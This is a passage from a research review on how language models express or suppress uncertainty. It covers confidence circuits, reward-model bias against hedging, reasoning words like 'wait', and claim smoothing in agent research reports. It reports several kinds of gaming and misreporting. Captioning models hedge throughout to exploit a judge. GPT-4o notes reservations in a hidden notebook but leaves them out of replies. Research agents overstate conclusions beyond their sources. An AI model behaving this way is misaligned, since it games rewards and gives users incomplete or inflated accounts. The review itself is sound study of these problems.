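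The gap between predicting choices and predicting correctness also appeared in four reasoning models, where its median was 0.16. The residual analysis is harder to interpret for these models because their uncertainty is spread over a long text, and the probability of the final answer captures little of it.

### Circuits that inflate ratings

Models often state too much confidence, and a stored estimate does not explain why. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, they replaced it with the right one and asked the model for a new rating.

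In some cases the rating dropped sharply, so the model gave its own wrong answer a higher confidence rating than the correct one. The researchers used these cases to trace which components caused the difference. Most of the effect came from components in the middle and later layers, and many of the same components appeared with different sets of questions. For each model, they identified 3,000 connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total. Removing these connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's internal preference for high ratings over low ones.

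The circuit responded to the answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer was correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the circuit biases the model towards high confidence by default. They traced it only in cases where a model was confidently wrong, so it may play a smaller part in other confidence ratings.

Reducing the activity of ten components lowered the confidence ratings on all the questions, not only those used to find the circuit. On PopQA, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. The improvement on MMLU, a set of exam questions, was smaller. These figures do not measure whether the new ratings separate right answers from wrong ones any better.

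### Directions for different kinds of uncertainty

A single rating also doesn't show why a model is uncertain. A question can be ambiguous, information can be missing, or sources can disagree, and each needs a different caveat. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes separate directions for these three kinds of uncertainty and a fourth for general doubt.

They started from words instead of answers, collecting words that express doubt and words that express certainty for each of the four kinds. They then estimated which changes to the activations at a middle layer would make each word more likely to appear later. For each kind, they subtracted the average change for the certainty words from the average for the doubt words to get one direction. Finally, they made the four directions perpendicular to one another.

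The method gives a reading for every token. When Qwen3.5 27B was asked whether Hamlet was left-handed and whether he loved Ophelia, the reading for missing information was strongest while the model wrote that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness. The reading for conflicting evidence was strongest while the model contrasted Hamlet's love with his cruelty.

These readings are easy to overinterpret. The researchers made the four directions perpendicular, so their separation is not a finding about the model. The map of a response shows only the mix of the four kinds of uncertainty at each token, so even a fully certain statement is shown with some mix of them. Better evidence comes from a preliminary test in which prompts created each kind of uncertainty without naming it. The resulting changes in the activations pointed towards fitting words, such as "ambiguous" for ambiguity and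 "controversial" for conflicting evidence.

Braun and colleagues also combined the directions into one score to predict which answers were wrong. Among responses of similar length, the score had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.68 in the three models. Multiplying it by the average spread of the models' token probabilities raised the AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.71. This is evidence that the directions measure doubt, but a combined score cannot show whether the model distinguishes four kinds of it.

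Steering along the directions made models hesitate even on simple questions. In one example, the researchers added the ambiguity direction during a model's reasoning, and the model lost confidence in the targeted passage. Besides predicting errors, the directions can therefore affect free text, although the evidence for this is mainly examples.

### Do these accounts conflict?

The studies describe one direction, four directions, 20 features and a circuit of 3,000 connections, but these numbers depend largely on the methods. Subtracting one average from another always gives one direction, and starting from four lists of words gives four. A model could have one direction that makes its answers sound more doubtful and others that distinguish the reasons for doubt.

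A more important difference is what the researchers had the models produce.

| Study | Output it explains |
|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Hedges and refusals in short answers |
| Mazzaccara and colleagues | "Might" and "could", refusals, and ratings from 1 to 5 |
| Braun and colleagues | Hesitation in free text, and prediction of errors |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Ratings on request |
| Kumaran | Ratings on request, and the later choice to withhold an answer |
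| Zhao and colleagues | Ratings on request |

The evidence for stored confidence, readiness to commit and inflation circuits all comes from ratings. Kumaran and colleagues checked that the answers in their experiment contained no hedges, so that they would not be measuring the effect of cautious wording. The model had an estimate of its confidence after those answers, but the answers did not express it.

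The rating studies differ most on what the rating reflects. Kumaran and colleagues describe a rich evaluation of the answer, while Zhao and colleagues describe a circuit that is largely insensitive to correctness. Both can be true if the model judges its answer by signs only weakly related to the truth, such as how familiar the answer seems, and a separate bias then raises the rating. The way researchers ask also matters. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, the directions for stated confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned when a Qwen model only rated its confidence, with a cosine of 0.26 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in one response, the two directions were largely opposed, with a cosine of −0.63.

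Uncertainty and error may also be partly separate inside a model before it puts anything into words. *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* (Patel, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined multiple-choice answers from Llama 3.1 8B. It found 700 features that were more active only when the model spread its probability over several options, 255 that were more active only when the model was wrong, and 102 linked to both. Switching off features linked only to errors barely changed the model's accuracy. But these groups depend heavily on the cutoff between confident and uncertain answers. With a looser cutoff, only 7.5% of the features linked only to errors stayed in that group.

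We don't yet know whether hedges draw on the same stored confidence as ratings. The box puzzles are the closest to a direct comparison. In those puzzles, the features that controlled "might" hardly changed the ratings, but the ratings were already stuck near the top of the scale.

In "probably Alex van Warmerdam", the hedge comes before the name, so it can draw only on what the activations contain at that point, when Kumaran's probe for the later choice scored 0.68 instead of 0.94. A hedge that follows the answer, such as "but I'm not certain", could also use the estimate that the model forms and stores only after writing the name. If models use that estimate, their hedges should match their confidence better after a claim than before it. Researchers could also test the link directly by swapping the activations after a confident answer with those after a doubtful one and checking whether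 the next sentence becomes more cautious.

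## How much of model hedging is style learned from people and from training?

Much of model hedging seems to be style. Changing the training or the instructions can make a model hedge far more or far less without changing its knowledge. But a phrase learned by imitation can still be informative. For example, reasoning models usually learn the word "wait" from their training text, and in one test a model wrote it about three times as often after an error as after a correct step.

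The clearest tests hold the facts fixed and change something else, such as the reward or what the user wants to hear.

### What hedges do in human academic writing

People hedge for several reasons. The linguist Ken Hyland (2005), in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, studied hedges in research articles by counting them and interviewing academics. A biologist who writes that a gene "may" contribute to a disease might want to state exactly how far the evidence goes. She might also want to protect her reputation in case the claim is wrong, or to show respect for colleagues by leaving them room to disagree. Hyland notes that it is often impossible to tell which motive is behind a particular hedge.

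A hedge that a writer adds to protect herself is still some evidence of doubt, because she has more reason to fear being wrong when she is unsure. But it also depends on how much an error would harm her, and a polite hedge depends mostly on who is reading. A model that imitates human writing learns all these uses of "may" together.

How much people hedge also depends on the custom of their field. In 56 articles from eight fields, Hyland found an average of 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words. The rate was 8.2 in electrical engineering, 9.6 in physics, 18.5 in philosophy and 20.0 in marketing. A mechanical engineer told him that it is "conventional to use these formulas to keep yourself out of the picture". A sociologist said he wanted to stand behind his claims even when he was uncertain.

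The interviews are direct evidence of convention, but the counts are harder to interpret. Marketing researchers cannot control the people they study as physicists control their equipment, so their conclusions may really be less certain. The same problem affects a comparison of articles with university textbooks in three fields. Hedges were almost three times as common in the articles, but textbooks mostly present claims that experts already accept.

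Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, came closer to holding the facts fixed by comparing sections of the same article. He had a language model, GPT-OSS 120B, rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion of articles from eight journals each stated the main result. In six of the journals, the discussion made the weakest claim. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections made similarly strong claims.

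The evidence for a result is the same throughout an article, so this difference probably comes from what authors expect each section to do. A model that imitates such articles would learn to hedge the same finding more in a discussion than in an abstract, regardless of its own confidence. However, one language model made all the ratings, and Thelwall did not compare them with human ratings because he wanted to know how a language model would read the claims.

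### What models pick up from training text

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports counts of hedges in pretraining text and four instruction-tuning datasets, and finds that their frequency varies by subject. The counts alone do not show that models copy this pattern.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) estimates which training examples most influenced the confidence a model stated in an answer, using 11 open models with public training data. It compares the influence of examples about the subject of the question with that of examples that express confidence. If a model says it is 90% sure of the capital of Mauritania, the influence could come mainly from text about Mauritania or from unrelated text in which people say how sure they are.

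The study concludes that models do not fully base their stated confidence on relevant content and partly mimic the language of certainty. Post-training increased this mimicry in some models and reduced it in others. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments that also suggest imitation.

These results partly fit both hypotheses. Any model has to learn the words for confidence from human writing. It could learn the phrase "90% sure" from unrelated conversations and still use its own estimate to decide when to write it.

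### How rewards discourage hedging

Preference training often relies on a reward model, which scores answers in place of human judges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested an early open reward model with questions about capital cities. Plain responses scored 4.03 on average. Responses expressing certainty ("I'm 100% certain") scored 0.82, and responses expressing doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe") scored −1.86. A language model trained on these scores would learn to leave out both kinds of phrase, especially the expressions of doubt.

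The human preferences behind this reward model were much weaker. In the datasets its developers used, people chose text that expressed doubt only 9% less often than plain text.

Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-3 and Llama 2 models from different stages of training by prompting them to indicate how certain they were. The base models expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the preference-trained versions expressed certainty more often. A version of GPT-3 with instruction tuning but no preference training behaved like the base model, which suggests that preference training caused the change.

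Newer reward models seem to be more biased against hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the same early model and four recent ones on four sets of multiple-choice questions. It added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and otherwise left the wording almost unchanged. A good reward model should prefer the hedged version of a wrong answer, because that version misleads the reader less.

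| Reward model | How often it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the right answer had a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| The early model (DeBERTa) | 27–39% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points |

The ranges cover the four sets of questions. The last column shows how much less often a reward model chose the right answer over a wrong one when the right answer included a hedge. It exaggerates the difference between old and new models, because the early model was weak at these tasks and had less accuracy to lose. The middle column avoids this problem and also shows a stronger bias in most of the newer models. The Llama-based Skywork model led a major ranking of reward models at the time, yet on school mathematics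 it preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer in fewer than 1% of cases.

Fein and colleagues then reduced the bias by finding a hedging direction in each reward model's activations, much as Ji and colleagues did in language models, and removing that direction.

The table shows how often the Llama-based Skywork model preferred the direct version of a correct answer on one set of questions.

| | Reward model could pick out the right answer | Reward model could not |
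|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 98.8% | 87.2% |
| After the change | 74.3% | 23.1% |

Before the change, the reward model scored hedged answers lower whether or not it could answer the question. Afterwards, it usually scored the direct answer higher when it could answer the question and the hedged one higher when it could not. A general penalty on hedging had therefore hidden a more sensible pattern. The result was less clear in mathematics, where this reward model still scored the direct version higher about half the time on questions it got wrong.

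This is good evidence that reward models penalise hedging as a style. It is weaker evidence about the language models people use, because Fein and colleagues did not train any language models on these rewards, and leading companies generally do not publish their reward models.

Neither study tested boilerplate disclaimers, which developers such as OpenAI request directly on some topics. Preference training could therefore make "probably" rarer while preserving the disclaimers, and neither effect would have to depend on the model's confidence.

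### How rewards encourage hedging

Some rewards encourage hedging instead. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes training image-captioning models with a judge that compares the claims in different captions. A model can exploit such a judge by hedging throughout, presumably because the judge is less likely to mark "possibly a dog" as false than "a dog".

The training recipe therefore includes a penalty. It counts phrases such as "possibly", "seems" and "might be", allows longer captions more of them for free, and reduces the reward for the rest:

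> new reward = old reward × e^(−0.1 × number of excess hedges)

One excess hedge multiplies the reward by 0.905, and five multiply it by 0.607. The formula does not depend on whether the model was unsure what the image showed. A model trained this way would learn to hedge less about both blurry and clear images, unless the rest of the reward trained it to treat them differently.

### Where "wait" comes from

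Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" Many people inferred that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer, had taught these models to doubt their own work. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Inherited, Not Invented* by tracing the word "wait" through the training of open models.

In 18 cases, developers or the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. But 13 of 14 models began using it when developers fine-tuned them on written examples of reasoning. In OLMo-3, an open model with published checkpoints, the rate of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a stage of training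 that included such examples.

Reinforcement learning can still change how often a model writes "wait" after it has learned to use the word. One training recipe raised the rate in OLMo-3 from about 5 to 12 per 1,000 tokens. Another removed the word from a small Qwen model that the researchers had taught to use it. After 400 steps, it did not write "wait" once in three million tokens, although its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Comparing how often two models write "wait" may therefore reveal more about their training than about their uncertainty.

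To find out whether the word carries information within one model, Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 the beginnings of solutions, with or without an arithmetic error that they had inserted. They then checked whether "wait" appeared in the next two sentences. From the two rates, they calculated a standard measure of how well a signal separates two situations:

> d′ = z(rate after an error) − z(rate without an error)

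Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and a d′ of 0 would mean the word gave no information.

| OLMo-3 | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" without an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 |
| After reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 |

The word "wait" became a better signal of errors, but the model also wrote it more often when nothing was wrong. At the later rates, if one step in 20 contained an error, only about 13% of the steps followed by "wait" would be wrong.

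"Wait" is therefore a learned expression that the model also uses in response to mistakes. But this result may not apply to doubt about facts, because a model can detect an arithmetic error by redoing the sum.

### Hesitation after the answer has settled

If hesitation words reflected doubt about the final answer, they should become rarer once the model has settled on one. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for that point in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* by cutting a model's reasoning short after each sentence and making it answer immediately. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that most increased the model's confidence.

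The change was usually abrupt. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest rise in confidence in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The change came after about 43% to 68% of this model's reasoning, depending on the dataset. In a Gemma model, it often came after only 13% to 23%.

The researchers checked the boundary by altering 20% of the numbers either before or after it in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after, so the later text had much less effect on the answer.

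Yet sentences began with words such as "wait", "but" and "check" about as often after the boundary as before it. None of the words counted showed a consistent shift across all three models. A reader could not tell from the word "wait" whether the answer was still undecided.

This is some of the strongest evidence against treating hesitation words as reports of confidence in the answer, because the model's confidence changed sharply without a similar change in wording. But a person may also check a sum after becoming fairly sure of it, and a "wait" may concern one step instead of the final answer. That would fit the way inserted errors affected the use of "wait" in OLMo-3. The study also covered only problems on which reasoning greatly raised the model's confidence, and forcing a model to answer early may make it look more settled than it is.

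For *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, label what teachers were doing in mathematics lessons and explain each label. In 30,300 explanations, words such as "might" and "could" were more common when the label was wrong. A classifier that used only the words in the explanations predicted with 81% accuracy whether the labels were correct.

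This finding does not contradict the one about the commitment boundary, because Ahtisham and colleagues compared right answers with wrong ones, whereas Scalena and colleagues compared earlier and later parts of the same reasoning. The explanations Ahtisham and colleagues studied were also short justifications of a label, not the reasoning that led to it.

Ahtisham and colleagues interpret the tentative words as a sign that the models were partly aware of their uncertainty, but one of their examples suggests another reason. In an explanation of a wrong label, a model wrote that the teacher was clarifying the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". Here "might" is part of the idea being discussed in the classroom and doesn't indicate that the model doubted its label. The software counted words by category, so it could not separate this use from a model's own hedging. The result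 therefore fits both hypotheses, because if lessons with tentative discussion are harder to label, "might" would appear more often in explanations of wrong labels even if no model ever used it to express doubt.

### When the user wants confidence

Pressure from the user changes a model's wording even when the facts stay the same. A small study posted on an online forum tested this with eight scenarios, each containing something a careful answer should mention, such as a false premise or a claim that nobody could support. Four models answered each scenario twice in each condition, so there were only 16 answers per model per condition.

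The table shows how many of the 16 answers told the user about the problem, at least in part.

| Model | No pressure | User penalises hedging and prefers short answers | User wants confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| Grok 4 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 | 2 | 9 |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret, especially as two answers to the same scenario are likely to be similar. The fall from 13 to 2 for Gemini is harder to explain by chance. The evidence had not changed, so someone who read the later answers without asking for warnings would have missed some that the model could give. The request to be brief may explain part of the fall.

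Pressure could change a model's judgement as well as its wording. In a separate test without pressure, the same study gave each model a notebook that the user could not see. In 5 of 16 cases, GPT-4o wrote a reservation in the notebook but left it out of the reply. Gemini did so in 2 cases, and Claude and Grok in none. In one case, GPT-4o wrote an advertisement claiming that a herbal supplement helped manage anxiety and insomnia. It wrote in the notebook that it had avoided claiming a cure because of regulatory and ethical concerns, but the advertisement contained no such warning.

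The notebook may have prompted the model to produce a reservation that it would not have produced otherwise. But GPT-4o revised its answer in 4 of the 5 cases after it received a related task, so the notes may have reflected something that affected its behaviour. Neither of Gemini's two answers changed.

When the prompt asked for confidence, GPT-4o stopped stating its uncertainty outright in 6 of 15 answers to hard questions. Those six answers still averaged one hedge word each, compared with none in its answers to easy questions. This small result suggests that asking for confidence can remove explicit statements of uncertainty but leave hedge words that still track the difficulty of the question.

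In the forum study, the answer's intended reader made little difference. Similarly, Sadi and colleagues found that claiming to be a physician did not reduce safety caveats. The user's apparent goal had more effect than their identity.

### Do AI reviewers reward modest claims?

Evidence from AI reviewers points against another possible explanation, that models learn to write scope limits because their judges like modest wording. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told two language models to rewrite 120 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, changing the presentation but preserving the scientific content. One version described the findings as broadly as the evidence allowed, and another tied them more closely to the settings tested. Other pairs of versions varied the claims of novelty or the emphasis on favourable comparisons.

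Five AI reviewers scored the papers. The table shows the average change from the original version.

| What the rewrite changed | Bolder version | More cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the findings | +0.136 | −0.289 |
| Claims of novelty | +0.187 | −0.353 |
| Emphasis on comparisons | +0.289 | −0.303 |

The narrower scope language lowered the score about twice as much as the broader language raised it. Both effects were modest. By comparison, telling the reviewers to be strict lowered the average score by 1.36 points. The size of the effects, and sometimes their direction, varied between reviewers.

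Rewriting alone does not explain the penalty, because rewrites with simpler or more elaborate vocabulary changed the average score by less than 0.02. But the rewriting models could edit the whole text, including captions and tables. The automatic checks covered only items such as citations, equations and code, so some of the narrower versions may also have become less clear or lost useful detail.

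Training a model on these reviewers' scores would probably discourage accurate scope limits, although Li and colleagues did not test this. If the model still included such limits, it would be doing so despite the reward.

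## Do model-written reports keep the scope limits of their sources?

Model-written summaries and research reports often drop the scope limits of their sources, usually by stating findings more broadly than the sources do. Readers can check this by comparing a report with the documents it cites. Studies of scope limits therefore measure how well a report's claims fit its evidence, and they don't need to estimate the model's own confidence.

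### Summaries of single papers

For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Most summarized abstracts from leading medical and scientific journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles.

Two coders looked for three signs of a broad conclusion in each original text and each summary:

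- A generic statement describes a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense result applies to people in general, whereas "the treatment reduced pain" describes what happened in one sample.
- A recommendation turns a finding into advice, for example that doctors should consider a diet.

Peters and Chin-Yee counted a text with any of these as generalised. They judged only whether the summary went further than the original, not whether the broader conclusion was justified.

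The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and of each model's summaries of them, had a generalised conclusion.

| | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
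| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to generalise, and across the models it nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may prompt them, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this. The instruction also didn't mention scope, so a model could have followed it by getting the names and numbers right. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7, where temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

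For the full articles, the researchers also had expert-written summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which reports new research to doctors. These were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The ratio of the percentages is smaller than the odds ratio. For example, if 40% of the experts' summaries had a generalised conclusion, 76% of the models' summaries would. The gap might have been smaller if the models had been compared with press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate.

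The overall count depends heavily on tense. Generic statements and recommendations are normally in the present tense, so a text that contains either usually has a present-tense conclusion too. In the detailed results for four older models, the number of summaries that became generalised always equalled the number that changed from past to present tense.

A change of tense can be harmless. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with fewer cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but kept the population and the comparison with patients who had no surgery. LLaMA 3.3 omitted much more when it summarised a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The authors had concluded that two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA called the drug "an effective and safe treatment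 option" for this group, without mentioning the doses, the placebo or the 26 weeks.

Peters and Chin-Yee note that the models' broader claims often contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". A summary can therefore sound cautious and still omit a scope limit the reader needs. For example, a doctor who reads "Dulaglutide may be effective" does not learn that the trial lasted only half a year.

### Measuring smoothing in research reports

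A research agent searches the web, reads many sources and writes a long report with citations. The report's conclusions rarely correspond to one sentence in one paper, so comparing tenses is not enough. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) developed the SmoothScore method for such reports in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They call a conclusion smoothed if the cited documents support part of it, but the whole is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants.

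The method first extracts a report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, along with any nearby hedges and scope limits. One report in the study addressed whether reinforcement learning would become the main way to improve reasoning models. One of its conclusions was that reinforcement learning would become "a mainstream component of reasoning-model training".

Two agents then search the full text of every document the report cites, one for evidence that supports the conclusion and the other for evidence that contradicts or limits it. The support agent found 61 items, including a DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. The skeptic agent found 77, including a strong reasoning model that developers had trained on only 1,000 examples and without reinforcement learning.

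The method next groups the evidence by aspect, the part of the conclusion it concerns. Here the aspects included gains on tasks with checkable answers, reliance on a good automatic checker, and cost. A judge can then compare evidence on the same point, even when it comes from different documents.

Finally, the judge, GPT-5, decides how much the conclusion would have to change to match the evidence:

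| Score | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat, leaving the conclusion otherwise intact |
| 3 | Change something important, such as the scope, a comparison or the level of confidence |
| 4 | Narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

The conclusion about reinforcement learning scored 2. It needed a caveat that the method works best where a program can check the answers. The skeptic agent had found more items than the support agent, but the score doesn't depend on the count. The report had claimed only that reinforcement learning would be one mainstream component. Evidence that other methods also work does not contradict that claim.

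### Results for seven systems

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on 125 questions from four datasets. Four of the systems were general models with web search: OpenAI's GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5. The other three were Google's Gemini Deep Research and two open research agents, DR Tulu and QUEST. The researchers call a conclusion materially smoothed if it scores 3 or more, and severely smoothed if it scores 4 or 5. The ranges in the table cover the four datasets.

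| System | Average score | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 | 1.82–1.93 | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 | 1.66–1.95 | 23–32% | 2–4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.20–2.42 | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.30–2.55 | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu | 2.49–2.70 | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST | 2.50–2.88 | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.05–3.27 | 85–93% | 23–35% |

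Even the best systems overstated about a quarter of their main conclusions. Few of these needed to be replaced entirely, so most had some basis in the sources.

Gemini wrote the longest reports and cited the most documents, averaging 39 per report on one dataset compared with 9 for Luna. But citing many sources probably does not cause smoothing by itself, because among reports from the same system, the number of citations had almost no correlation with the score (0.03).

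Smoothing also seemed to depend on the question. It was more pronounced when a user asked which of two approaches was more promising. Being asked to compare encourages the agent to favour one approach, and it may then drop qualifications that weaken its choice. Broad requests for an overview had a similar effect, because agents combined separate results into one conclusion or generalised from a single finding.

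### From two test environments to a general rule

One of Sonnet 5's conclusions was broader in scope than its source. It compared two ways of training language models, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (training on written examples). Sonnet 5 wrote that reinforcement learning generalises to new variants of a task, while fine-tuning "tends to memorize training data" and struggles outside it.

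The contrast appears to come from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on GeneralPoints, an arithmetic card game, and V-IRL, a visual navigation task. Models trained with reinforcement learning performed better when the rules or the visual setting changed. But they had all first gone through supervised fine-tuning, which the paper's introduction describes as still necessary to stabilise the format of their answers.

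Sonnet 5's conclusion leaves out both test environments and the need for fine-tuning. It also conflicts with other evidence in the cited documents. The judge noted direct evidence that fine-tuning can generalise and sometimes does better than reinforcement learning, whose gains depend on the reward, the starting model and the computing power available. The conclusion scored 4. A version that kept these limits might read:

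> In a card game and a navigation task, reinforcement learning after fine-tuning generalised better than fine-tuning alone. Other studies have found that fine-tuning can also generalise, and the result depends on the reward and the starting model.

The paper's title is as broad as Sonnet 5's conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee compare a summary with its source's wording, so by their standard a summary of this paper alone could have repeated the title without overgeneralising. SmoothScore compares a conclusion with the evidence in all the cited documents, so it can also detect an overstatement that began in a source.

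### Qualifications the model may never have read

Research agents open few of the pages they cite. On the largest dataset, Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and relied on search snippets for the rest. The snippets had a median length of 585 characters. In 45 of its 65 reports, Luna opened none of the cited pages. Sonnet 5 fetched the full text of 2% of its cited pages, but it may have read more, because Anthropic's search tool returns page content in an encrypted form that the researchers could not inspect.

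Suppose an agent summarising the magnesium trial sees only a snippet that doesn't mention the participants' age or insomnia. If it writes that magnesium helps people fall asleep, it isn't hiding doubt, because it never saw the information that should have made it doubtful. It would have to read more of the source to include the missing limit, and training it to express its confidence better would not change that.

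Reading only abstracts creates a milder version of this problem. Thelwall warns that models without access to full texts may report results with too much certainty, because abstracts often state results more strongly than discussion sections do.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested how much reading matters by having Luna and Sonnet 5 answer 61 of the questions again. In some versions, they turned off web search and gave each model the full text of the documents its first report had cited. In some, they added calibration instructions that told the model to state the conditions in which a result was shown, report disagreements between sources, avoid combining findings into a stronger claim, and avoid conclusive language without clear support.

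| Share of conclusions materially smoothed | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with calibration instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with calibration instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions and documents together reduced smoothing by more than the sum of their separate effects. For Luna, instructions alone reduced it by about 4 percentage points and documents alone by about 6, but the two together reduced it by 17. This makes sense if an agent needs both the qualification and a reason to include it.

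Sonnet 5 still overstated half of its conclusions when it had the full documents in its prompt, so lack of access to them cannot explain all the smoothing. Instructions alone reduced its overstatement more than documents alone did, so part of the problem seems to have been a writing style it could change when asked.

Opening a source page does not ensure that a report keeps the source's scope limits. On the largest dataset, QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited, far more than Luna, but it materially smoothed 55% of its conclusions. A second model reads each page for QUEST and returns extracts relevant to QUEST's request. Those extracts may leave out qualifications that the request did not cover.

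The improved conclusions often contained more detail, not just more hedges. For one question, Luna compared LIMO and s1, two papers on training reasoning models with small sets of examples. Using web search, Luna wrote that LIMO "appears stronger in broad benchmark performance", which scored 4 despite the hedge. With the full documents, it wrote that the papers evaluated their models differently, so LIMO's higher scores did not prove it was better. This conclusion scored 1. When Luna also had the calibration instructions, its nearest equivalent conclusion scored 3, so the combination did not improve every answer.

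### How reliable is SmoothScore?

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and differed by no more than one point 96% of the time. GPT-5 agreed with the first researcher about as often, giving the same score 56% of the time and differing by no more than one point 93% of the time.

Agreement was weaker on whether a conclusion was materially smoothed. The first annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored that high. The percentages for each system are therefore rough, and a different reader could count different conclusions as materially smoothed.

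The choice of judge affects the scores more than the ranking. The table shows average scores for the three systems in this check.

| Judge | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

All four raters ranked the systems in the same order, but the gap between Luna and Gemini was 1.33 in GPT-5's scores and 0.75 in the human annotator's. OpenAI made both GPT-5 and the two systems that scored best. Judges from Google and Anthropic also rated Luna above Gemini, so favouritism is unlikely to explain that result. However, the check did not include Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.5, so the evidence for the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic systems comes only from GPT-5's scores.

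A separate test suggests that the support and skeptic agents find useful material. When Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports using the extracted evidence, their scores on an expert-written quality rubric rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points. Revising with the full documents, which were five to ten times as long, raised the scores by 4.1 and 9.7 points. Revising without any new material made little difference.

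SmoothScore measures overstatement and doesn't penalize conclusions that are too weak. An agent could therefore score well by writing only vague conclusions, much as a model can get a good faithfulness score by hedging every answer equally. The calibration instructions also closely resemble the judge's criteria, so some of the improvement may come from wording that suits the judge. In examples the researchers examined, the conclusions usually kept their main point and the added text contained real conditions, which suggests the agents weren't just writing more vaguely.

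The study did not score reports by human experts, so it cannot show whether people would smooth less when summarising the same documents.

### Certainty in health research

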